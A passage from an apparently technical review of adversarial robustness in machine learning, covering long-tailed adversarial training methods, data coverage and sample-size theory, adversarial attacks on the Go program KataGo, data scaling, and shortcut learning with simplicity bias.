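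The third cause, difficulty, does not depend on imbalance. On balanced CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found only minor differences in clean accuracy between classes but large ones in robust accuracy. Birds, cats and deer were much easier to attack than the rest. In the network's feature space, the cats formed a loose cluster that overlapped with others, and under attack all three classes scattered more widely. *To Be Robust or to Be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) treats such inequality as a fairness problem. It is one of seven papers Zhang and colleagues list on how to reduce this inequality in balanced data.

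Difficulty cannot explain why trucks do so badly in CIFAR-10-LT, because they are not among the weak classes when the data are balanced. Difficulty does limit what a correction based only on class counts can achieve, because such a correction gives no extra help to a class that is hard but common, such as cats. Cats are the fourth most common class in CIFAR-10-LT, and under plain adversarial training their accuracy was higher than on balanced data, since the network was biased towards them over the six rarer classes. *TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reported that cats were among the weakest classes once AT-BSL had removed that advantage.

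### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Cho and colleagues adversarially train a teacher network on their balanced set for 30 epochs. They then train a student network on the full long-tailed data with balanced softmax, adding a loss term that pulls the student's output for each attacked image towards the teacher's output for the unaltered one. The method is called self-distillation because the teacher and student have the same design. The teacher is a mediocre classifier overall, but its strength on rare classes carries over to the student.

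At its best point in training, the student recognised 73.8% of unaltered trucks in CIFAR-10-LT and 36.9% under PGD. Half of the trucks it recognised therefore stayed correct under attack, compared with 8% for plain adversarial training. The student's average over all classes was 55%. Its improvement over earlier methods depends on when accuracy is measured. RoBal reached 33.1% on attacked trucks at its best point, so the gain there is 3.8 points. By the end of training, RoBal had fallen to 15.9% and AT-BSL from 22.0% to 8.7%, while the student was still at 36.2%. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 20.3 points, which compares the final values for the student and RoBal. For trucks, preventing this late decline, known as robust overfitting, therefore mattered as much as correcting the imbalance. With a larger network the student declined too, from 33.7% to 12.7% on attacked trucks.

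TAET uses the measured loss of each class instead of its image count. It trains on unaltered images for 40 epochs, then switches to adversarial training with a loss that averages over classes, penalises classes whose loss is far from the mean, and gives extra weight to those with the highest loss. A common class that the model classifies poorly, such as cats, can therefore also receive extra weight. At an imbalance ratio of 10, TAET's accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over classes, was 30.6%, compared with 25.3% for AT-BSL. At a ratio of 100, the figures were 23.0% and 18.3%. Accuracy on trucks under PGD at a ratio of 10 was 10% for plain adversarial training, 19% for AT-BSL and 27% for TAET. The percentages for each class are consistent with a long-tailed test set containing only 100 trucks, in which case TAET classified eight more trucks correctly than AT-BSL.

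Rankings like these can easily change between experiments. At an imbalance ratio of 50, Zhang and colleagues measured an accuracy under AutoAttack of 34.6% for AT-BSL and 27.9% for TAET, whereas Wang, Guo and colleagues found TAET more accurate than AT-BSL. Zhang and colleagues used a larger network and ran AT-BSL with data augmentation, which randomly varies the training images.

Their own method, RobustLT, appeared in May 2026 and changes the attack used in training instead of the scores. If the network has to withstand larger changes to trucks than to aeroplanes, it must leave more room around the trucks, which moves the boundary away from them. For two bell curves with unit variance whose means lie 2A apart, the boundary returns to the midpoint when

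(A − ε_common)² − (A − ε_rare)² = 2 log K

where the two ε are the sizes of the attacks on each class. With means 8 apart and a ratio of 100, attacks of 0.5 on the common class and about 2.26 on the rare one satisfy this. With means only 4 apart, no pair of sizes does, so the method cannot fully offset a severe imbalance between classes that are hard to tell apart.

Zhang and colleagues use this formula to derive a rule for many classes. The size of the attack grows with the square root of log K, where K is now the ratio of examples in the most common class to examples in the class being attacked. They scale the sizes so that the average over the training set stays at the usual limit. With their settings for CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50, training attacks change each colour value by up to 5.6 steps for aeroplanes and 12.9 for trucks, with an average limit of 8. The sizes start at zero and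 reach these values after 80% of the training.

At an imbalance ratio of 100, adding RobustLT to plain adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD on the eight rarest classes from 10.9% to 13.7%, and adding it to AT-BSL raised it from 26.4% to 32.3%. The gain over AT-BSL alone suggests that the larger attacks supplement the class-count correction rather than replace it.

Two other methods published in 2026 adjust the geometry of the classes. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, push the weight vectors of the last layer towards equal angles, the arrangement that imbalance destroys in minority collapse. They also penalise training attacks that move an image's features far from those typical of its class. On CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100, the full method reached 20.0% accuracy on rare classes under AutoAttack,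 against 11.2% for plain adversarial training. The equal angles alone raised accuracy from a slightly stronger baseline of 12.1% to 14.9%, and the penalty alone raised it to 15.8%.

Xian and colleagues support the first part with a theorem that guarantees a margin whenever the smallest angle between weight vectors is large enough. The guarantee can hold only for images whose features lie near the weight vector of their own class, because an image halfway between two vectors has no margin, whatever the angle between them. The paper's absolute figures are also hard to compare with others because its test set appears to be imbalanced. Plain adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 55.3% but an average over classes of 39.8%, and these two numbers would be equal on a balanced test set.

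*Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that attacked images of rare classes are mostly classified as one of a few common classes. Every ten epochs, its method, CGRm, attacks part of the training set and records which classes each class is mistaken for. For each class, it selects three rivals that are common, close to it in feature space, and often mistakenly predicted in its place. It then enforces a larger margin against those three only, and gives more weight to classes with low robust accuracy.

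CGRm also uses the class-count correction and sets attack sizes by RobustLT's rule. Zhao and colleagues tested the method with its parts removed one at a time. Removing the class-count correction, the oldest and simplest part, hurt most, lowering accuracy on the eight rarest classes under PGD from 27.1% to 20.5%. Removing the selected margins, the new part, lowered it to 24.6%.

### How much of the gap rebalancing closes

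Zhao and colleagues also tested several of these methods on the same network against AutoAttack, using training data with an imbalance ratio of 50 and a balanced test set. They report accuracy for all ten classes and for the eight rarest, so accuracy for the two most common can be calculated from these figures. AWP is a stronger form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights.

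| Method | Two most common classes | Eight rarest classes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.6% | 15.5% | 67 |
| AT-BSL | 57.8% | 22.6% | 35 |
| RoBal | 63.3% | 24.5% | 39 |
| Adversarial training with RobustLT | 78.9% | 17.8% | 61 |
| Adversarial training with CGRm | 64.7% | 25.1% | 40 |
| AWP | 86.6% | 14.8% | 72 |
| AWP with RobustLT | 76.3% | 24.7% | 52 |
| AWP with CGRm | 64.7% | 30.6% | 34 |

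Rebalancing closed up to about half of the gap, but much of the change came from the common classes getting worse. Adding CGRm to plain adversarial training narrowed the gap by 27 points, with the common classes losing 18 points and the rare ones gaining fewer than 10. For AT-BSL, the common classes lost 25 points and the rare ones gained 7. Average accuracy still rose slightly in both cases because there are four times as many rare classes as common ones.

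The gap also overstates the effect of imbalance. The two common classes are aeroplanes and cars, while the other eight include birds, cats and deer, which are easy to attack even in balanced data.

On CIFAR-100-LT, where the imbalance ratio was only 10, CGRm nearly eliminated the gap between rare and common classes. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 15.5% to 17.0% for the rarest 80 classes and fell from 25.0% to 18.1% for the other 20. The overall average dropped from 17.4% to 17.3%, so rebalancing here redistributed robustness without adding any. At a ratio of 50, which leaves the rarest class with 10 images, the self-distillation method of Cho and colleagues reached 5.2% under PGD on the ten rarest classes, compared with 0.9% for RoBal and 4.2% for AT-BSL in their tests.

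These levels matter most when an attacker can choose the class. Against the best method in the table, attacks succeed on about seven in ten images from the eight rarest classes of CIFAR-10-LT and about one in three from the two most common classes. Before rebalancing, the rate for the two most common classes was about one in seven.

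## Narrow data: how a model behaves where it saw no examples

Rebalancing changes how much each training example counts, but it cannot supply examples that nobody collected. A training set's coverage is the share of a model's later inputs that resemble at least one training example. Narrow data have low coverage. What counts as resemblance depends on the task.

A large dataset can still be narrow. A million video frames from one fixed camera above a road show one road from one angle, and most frames nearly repeat the frame before. A hundred photographs of a hundred different roads have much broader coverage, even if they are imbalanced, with 95 showing cars and only five showing lorries.

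Coverage also depends on the inputs the model later receives. Narrow training data does little harm while the camera stays on its post, but it matters once someone moves the camera to another road or a driver sticks patterned tape on a lorry to stop the model from detecting it.

### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure of narrowness is the duplicate rate, the share of training examples that are identical or nearly identical to another one. It is often high in recorded network traffic, where one tool can open thousands of similar connections. A dataset with a high duplicate rate is narrower than its size suggests, but one with a low rate can still be narrow.

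Local density is the number of training examples within a fixed distance of an input. It is informative only when measured around inputs the model will receive. When it is measured around the training examples themselves, near-duplicates raise it without extending coverage.

Effective dimension is the number of independent directions that account for most of the variation in the data. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculated it for two image datasets in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, but 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. For MNIST, whose images are handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, the number is 153. New images from the same source vary in the same few directions, so a model can still classify them accurately. But an attacker who can set every pixel can also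 change an image in the other directions, where the training images hardly differ.

A fourth test compares the accuracy of a model trained on a random 1% of the data with that of a model trained on all of it. If the two are close, the other 99% added little. But similar accuracy may only mean that the task is easy, and the test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so they share the same gaps.

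### Directions in which the data never vary

Suppose the corner pixels of every training image are black, with a value of zero. In a linear classifier, each training step changes a weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies, so the weights on the corner pixels keep the random values they had before training. This does no harm as long as the corners stay black.

An attacker can exploit the weights left on inputs that were always zero in training. Suppose a classifier answers "class A" whenever its score is positive. It has one informative input with a weight of 1, and 1,000 inputs that were zero throughout training and have leftover weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If the informative input is 1 and the others are zero, the score is 1. An attacker who changes each of the 1,000 inputs by 0.01, in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, lowers the score by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01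 = 1, which brings it to zero. To do the same through the informative input alone, the attacker would have to change it by 1, a hundred times as much.

Random changes of the same size have little effect on the score. If each of the 1,000 inputs moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically shifts by only 0.03. A classifier that withstands noise can therefore still be vulnerable to an attack. The attacker needs to know the signs of the weights, but can find them by changing one input at a time if they can see the classifier's score.

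Adding even a million examples with zeros in the same places would not change the weights on those inputs, and neither would rebalancing the classes.

Melamed and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of m neurons. Each neuron is a ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The data have d features but lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ directions unused, and training adjusts only the hidden layer's incoming weights. Along the unused directions, these weights again keep their random starting values. At any input in the subspace, the slope of the network's score along the unused directions is, with high probability, at least

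√( (k/m) × (ℓ/2d) )

where k is the number of neurons with a non-negative weighted sum at that input, called active neurons. With half of the neurons active and three quarters of the directions unused, the slope is at least 0.43. If it stayed constant, a score of 1 would fall to zero within a distance of 2.3. For comparison, an input with 3,072 features of size 1 has a length of 55.

The slope can change along the way, because neurons switch on and off, so a steep slope alone does not prove that an attack exists. A second theorem proves it directly. Some change of length at most

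8√2 × (size of the score) × (m/k′) × √(d/ℓ)

flips the answer, where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output counts towards the other class. Apart from its sign, the direction of this change is the same for every input, so an attacker has to find it only once. The change also moves the input away from all possible data of both classes, so it does not make the input resemble the class that the network now reports.

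The second theorem requires far more unused directions than neurons. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, it covers networks of only about eight neurons. Melamed and colleagues attribute this restriction to their method of proof. The theorem also assumes that the data do not vary at all in the unused directions, whereas real images vary a little in nearly all of them. It is therefore better evidence for how the weakness arises than for how large it is in practical networks.

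Starting training from smaller random values shrinks the leftover weights. If the starting values are ten times smaller, so is the slope along the unused directions. Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, also shrinks the leftover weights. It multiplies each one by 1 − ηλ at every training step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. If ηλ is 0.0001 in the example with 1,000 unused inputs, about 46,000 steps reduce the leftover weights from 0.1 to 0.001. The attacker then has to change each unused input by 1 instead of 0.01.

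Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network trained on MNIST images projected onto 32 directions. As the first layer's starting weights shrank, a PGD attack needed larger changes to succeed, both along the unused directions and when it could move in any direction. Smaller weights barely affected attacks confined to the data's 32 directions, so vulnerability within those directions must have another cause.

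### Too few examples

A shortage of data may be one cause of adversarial vulnerability. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study two equally common classes whose features are normally distributed. In a simple version of their model, each of d features equals 1 in one class and −1 in the other, plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The classifier can still work when the noise is large, with σ up to a constant times the fourth root of d, because it combines evidence from all the features.

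Suppose there are 10,000 features, σ is 5, and a learner trained on a single example from the first class uses that example's feature values as its weights. For new examples of that class, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier misclassifies fewer than one input in 10,000.

The weights of this classifier are mostly noise. Their average size is about 4.1, but the signal in each is only 1. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.25 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or roughly 10,200, which is more than the average score. This flips about half of the answers, although 0.25 is only a twentieth of the natural noise in a feature. Such a small shift is enough because the attacker can align every feature with the errors in the weights, which natural noise almost never does.

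More examples of the same kind help here. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights and reduces the average size of the weights to about 2.2. The attack then removes only about half of the average score, and the model gets fewer than one in 1,000 attacked inputs wrong. With 100 million features and a σ of 50, a single example still gives almost perfect clean accuracy, but the same protection against the attack takes about 400 examples.

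In general, Schmidt and colleagues show that the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows in proportion to ε²√d, where d is the number of features and ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one of them. They also prove that no learning method can do much better, since any method given fewer than ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor, has an expected error under attack close to one half. The proof uses one fixed change per class, so the result holds even if the attacker doesn't adapt to the classifier.

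The same model shows another weakness of the 1% test. Clean accuracy can be near its maximum after one example while robust accuracy still requires hundreds more, so data that look redundant in the test may matter a great deal for accuracy under attack.

How much extra data a classifier needs to withstand attacks depends on how the data is distributed. In a second model from the same paper, every feature is either 1 or −1 and flips at random with a probability somewhat below one half. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to withstand an attack. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to 1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and it needs no more data than a classifier that faces no attack. MNIST images, which are almost entirely black or white, resemble this second model. Adding a rounding step greatly reduced the number of MNIST images that networks needed for robust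 accuracy.

Experiments on photographs suggest that a shortage of data contributes to adversarial vulnerability. An adversarially trained network could fit attacked CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, but its accuracy on test images was only 47% when they were attacked, compared with about 87% when they were unaltered. Schmidt and colleagues also varied the size of the training set on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and found that accuracy on unaltered images levelled off well before accuracy on attacked ones.

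Xiong and colleagues surveyed 77 papers on how training data affect robustness and reached similar conclusions. Data with more features require more examples. Classes whose examples lie close together tend to be more robust, and adversarial examples often turn up in regions of low density. Wide separation between classes also helps, because an attacker has to change the input more. In one study they summarise, robustness required no extra data when the attack was much smaller than the distance between the classes. When the two were about equal, the extra data needed grew with the number of features.

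The survey also lists reasons for caution. Most of the experiments use images, and most of the proofs assume very simple distributions. The papers usually examine one property at a time, although the properties interact. For example, removing features lowers the dimension but may also bring the classes closer together. Researchers also have no standard way to measure the separation between classes in a real dataset, so it is hard to use these conclusions to make predictions about a particular dataset.

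### A Go program trained on its own games

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, is a hard test for the idea that narrow data cause vulnerability. It generates its training data by playing against itself, and by 2022 its developers had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor. The data are plentiful and both sides play to win, but the opponent is always a copy of KataGo, so positions that neither copy would steer towards are missing or very rare.

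Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. These programs could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its parameters. The first attack exploited a detail of the scoring rules used in computer Go by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

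After the researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, they trained a second attacker with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This one leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. Search makes the attack only slightly harder. KataGo lost 97% of games at about 4,096 visits (positions examined) per move, and 72% at 10 million, which can take over an hour per move.

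For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The attacker's forecasts in the same games were less confident and changed more gradually.

The attackers lose to amateur Go players, so they do not win by being stronger. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without any help from a computer. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Finding the weakness took a lot of computation, but using it afterwards took almost none. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited it in this way before. Ordinary play had not led to these positions often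 enough to reveal the problem.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. But after further training against the defended networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the ring.

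Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against the latest attacker. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts directly. The table shows results from both papers and from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later work.

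| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
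| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Nearly all the other successful attacks are variations on the ring attack. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, also classed the new attack on the nine-round network and the attack on the transformer as ring attacks.

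The first patch stopped an attack by adding a few positions to the training data, so the absence of those positions was at least part of the problem. But a lack of similar examples cannot fully explain the network's losses. After nine rounds, it had trained on a large number of ring positions and won almost every game against earlier attackers that used them. It still lost to rings with a different size, location or pattern of stones inside, although people find all of these equally easy to defend against. The network generalized from its examples to a much smaller set of positions than a person would.

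The transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program explores little when its opponent plays the same way it does, but they did not test this by training a program against varied opponents. They also leave open the possibility that the weakness comes from deep learning more generally.

The defences did make attacks take more computation. Training the new attacker against the nine-round network took less than 5% of the computation used to train the network itself, but this attacker hardly ever won once KataGo searched 4,096 positions. The ninth attacker took 26%, and it won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions.

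### Whether more and broader data help

If too few examples cause part of the vulnerability, adding examples should reduce it, and they need not have labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and answers that change when the attack alters the input, which can be checked without labels. They prove for a simple model that, with enough unlabelled data, achieving robust accuracy takes hardly more labelled data than achieving clean accuracy, and they improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adding unlabelled data.

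RobustBench, a public leaderboard based mainly on AutoAttack, shows how much extra training images help on CIFAR-10. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) has two entries with the same network design. The one trained on CIFAR-10 alone has a robust accuracy of 57.1%, and the one trained with extra images reaches 65.9%. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) reaches 57.1% without extra images and 67.7% with 20 million synthetic ones, even though the second network is slightly smaller. No rebalancing method in the previous section gained nearly as much under AutoAttack from data alone, although those methods had the harder task of working with thinned-out datasets.

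In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% after training with 300 million synthetic images. The model Bunzel described, which scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, ranked second because an attack adapted to its design had lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, the best model on RobustBench reached only 42.66% after training with 50 million synthetic images.

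The leading CIFAR-10 model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of eight sizes on between 5 and 100 million synthetic images from generators of different quality, and fitted the results to the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E both depend on the quality of the images, so poor images make increasing D less useful and raise the loss that no amount of data can remove. For the worst generator, additional computation was best used mostly to enlarge the network. For good ones, network size and number of images should grow at similar rates.

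The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Their best model used a little over 10²¹ operations. Because the estimate extrapolates across many orders of magnitude, the exact figure is not reliable, but it is evidence that increasing data and model size alone is impractical.

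In a small study, people also misclassified about 10% of the images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best model, because the changes had made the original labels poor descriptions of the pictures. The model's answers on those images may not be errors, so a realistic maximum accuracy is about 90%. The best model is about 16 points below that and 26 points below 100%.

Extra data can also affect how much accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) a model loses when it is made robust. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for simple distributions, additional data can at first widen the difference in clean error between adversarially trained and ordinary models, and only later narrow it. The best current models seem to be past that point. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% clean accuracy, compared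 with 87.49% for all 98 on the leaderboard. However, the most robust models also tend to be larger, so data may not fully explain their higher accuracy.

Synthetic images imitate those in CIFAR-10, so they fill the gaps between existing examples more than they add new kinds of picture. Models that learn from the web are a better test of breadth. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They counted an attack as successful when it changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and fitted the average success rate, in per cent, to

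success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

Increasing the training set from 1.2 million to 22 billion images thus lowers the rate from about 36% to 23%. Larger training sets often came with larger networks, so even this modest gain is not all due to data. A tenfold increase in network size was associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points. A version of DINOv2, a model trained on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on roughly 155 times as many images from the web did almost as well. Careful selection can evidently make up for having far fewer images, as one would expect if additional images mostly repeat what a dataset already contains.

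The attacks in this study were coloured masks, random perturbations, image corruptions and changes of artistic style, and none were optimised against a particular model. The rates therefore measure brittleness more than adversarial vulnerability. Web-scale data alone offer little protection against optimised attacks. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of pictures paired with text, but a change of at most 1/255 per colour value can make it misclassify an image, according to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025). *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) attacked two models that answer questions about pictures. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points for LLaVA and by about 10 for Llama 3.2 Vision. These are older open models, and the results may not carry over to the strongest systems of late 2026.

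Protection against optimised attacks does not guarantee good results on difficult natural images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) used ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, to test a version of CLIP designed to withstand attacks. This version classified 34.2% of the photographs correctly, fewer than ordinary CLIP. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same general type, did best in nearly all of the paper's tests. The paper suggests that more varied training data may be the reason, but SigLIP2 also uses a different training method from CLIP, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

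## Shortcuts: why models rely on the most frequent cue

Besides leaving gaps, narrow data often contain a cue that accompanies the label because of how the examples were collected. If most training photographs of cows show them on grass, a network can learn to classify cows by detecting grass, and it will then miss a cow on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) group the rules a network can learn according to which data they work on. An overfitted rule works only on the training examples. A shortcut rule also works on new examples from the same source, but it fails on examples from a different source, where the intended rule still works.

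A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset, including its test set, but does not reliably predict it in other data. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separated the two classes, and the network learned position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the class.

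### Shortcuts and fragile features

Some features generalise well but are easy for an attacker to change. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define these features for two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed every input, within a set limit, to make y × f(x) as small as possible. They call a feature "non-robust" if it is useful but not robustly useful.

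To show that such features exist, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. An image that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly when the new labels were random. When they relabelled every class as one particular other class, so that the visible content always indicated the wrong answer, accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of those classes.

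Shortcuts and fragile cues are defined by different kinds of change, so a cue can be one without being the other. Grass is a shortcut for recognizing cows, but it is not fragile, because replacing a meadow with sand changes much of the picture. A faint texture that appears with cats in photographs from every camera is fragile but not a shortcut. A faint trace left by the one camera that took all the cat pictures is both.

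*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* allows for other causes of vulnerability and cites adversarial examples that do not rely on fragile features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these features are and proposes a stricter test, in which a feature must also help models trained by other methods.

### A cue that agrees with the label 95% of the time

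Suppose a network must decide whether two shapes in a picture are the same, and a grey border happens to surround most of the matching pairs.

| Left shape | Right shape | Correct answer | Pictures with border | Pictures without border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Circle | Same | 95 | 5 |
| Square | Square | Same | 95 | 5 |
| Circle | Square | Different | 5 | 95 |
| Square | Circle | Different | 5 | 95 |

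The border alone gives the right answer for 380 of the 400 pictures. Either shape alone gives the right answer only half the time, so a network that relies on the shapes must compare them.

With cross-entropy loss, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to its error, which is 1 minus the probability given to the correct answer. At the start, every probability is about 50%, so every error is about 0.5. On a weight attached to the border, 95% of the pictures pull one way and 5% the other, for a net pull of 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45 per picture. The pulls on a weight attached to a single shape cancel out. So the network can use the border immediately, but it has to learn a neuron that combines both shapes before the real difference lowers the loss.

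Once the network predicts the label from the border with 95% confidence, its average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20. The error is now 0.05 on the 380 ordinary pictures and 0.95 on the 20 exceptions, or 0.095 on average. Even if the network already had a neuron that compared the shapes, the gradient on that neuron's weight would be only a fifth as large as at the start.

The 20 exceptions account for half of the remaining gradient magnitude and three quarters of the remaining loss. Training on them may eventually make the network learn the comparison. But a large network can also memorise the 20 pictures by their incidental details, which leaves hardly any error to learn from. Such a network will misclassify new exceptions, and anyone who can add or remove a border can choose its answer.

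Each class already has 200 pictures, so balancing the classes would not help. Counting each exception 19 times would make the border useless as a cue, but someone would have to notice the border first, and the network could still memorise the exceptions.

### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strongly networks are biased toward simple features. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. The simplest features need a single threshold. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, which takes four thresholds, and a 7-slab feature takes six.

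Their first dataset had one single-threshold feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they replaced feature values with random ones unrelated to the label. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they randomized the simple feature, but did not change when they randomized all 49 others. Yet networks trained without the simple feature learned the others and reached 100% accuracy. The result also held with 249 complex features and across several network designs and training methods.

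In a version with images, each input showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, even though one of them distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Networks can rely on a simple cue even when other cues are more reliable. Shah and colleagues made a simple feature uninformative for 10% of examples, so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, and combined it with 49 more complex "seven-slab" features that each predicted every label. They searched 180 training settings for each of six networks. The resulting networks reached 98.4% to 99.9% accuracy on the training data but only 94.0% to 94.9% on test data, and accuracy fell to about 50% when the simple feature was scrambled. The networks had memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning any of the 49 perfect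 features.

Relying on one feature also reduces the margin. An attacker must change many features to fool a classifier that averages evidence from d of them, and the classifier's L2 margin grows with √d. The margin of a network that uses only one feature does not grow with d. Shah and colleagues computed perturbations that each fooled the networks on many inputs, and found that over 99% of each perturbation's size fell on the simplest feature. On the digit-and-photograph images, an L∞ attack of size 0.3 cut accuracy from almost 100% to 0.1% or less.

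Adversarial training raised accuracy under that attack to between 98.1% and 99.1%, but the networks still ignored the photographs. Relying on the digit was therefore not enough to explain the vulnerability, because a network could rely on it entirely and still withstand the attack. In another dataset, the simple features limited robustness. The largest possible margin was 0.62 using all the features, but 0.30 using only the simple ones. Adversarially trained networks used only the simple features and withstood attacks of size up to 0.25. When the training attacks were 0.3 or larger, training failed and accuracy dropped to 50%.

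All of these datasets were artificial. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work used such data because real images have no agreed list of features. They give a general definition of simplicity bias and show that networks with one hidden layer have this bias.

### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term "gradient starvation" for what happened to the shape comparison in the example above. Frequent features reduce the error so much that rarer ones get little of the gradient. Suppose every example of a class contains one feature, a share λ of them also contains a second, and neither occurs in the other class. If training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ, then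 under simplifying assumptions its confidence on an input with only the second feature is at most

1 / (1 + (δ/(1 − δ))^λ)

If λ = 0.1 and the model is trained to 99% confidence, this limit is 61%. Training to 99.99% confidence raises it only to 72%. For a feature that appears in 1% of the examples, the corresponding limits are 51% and 52%, even though the feature identifies the class perfectly.

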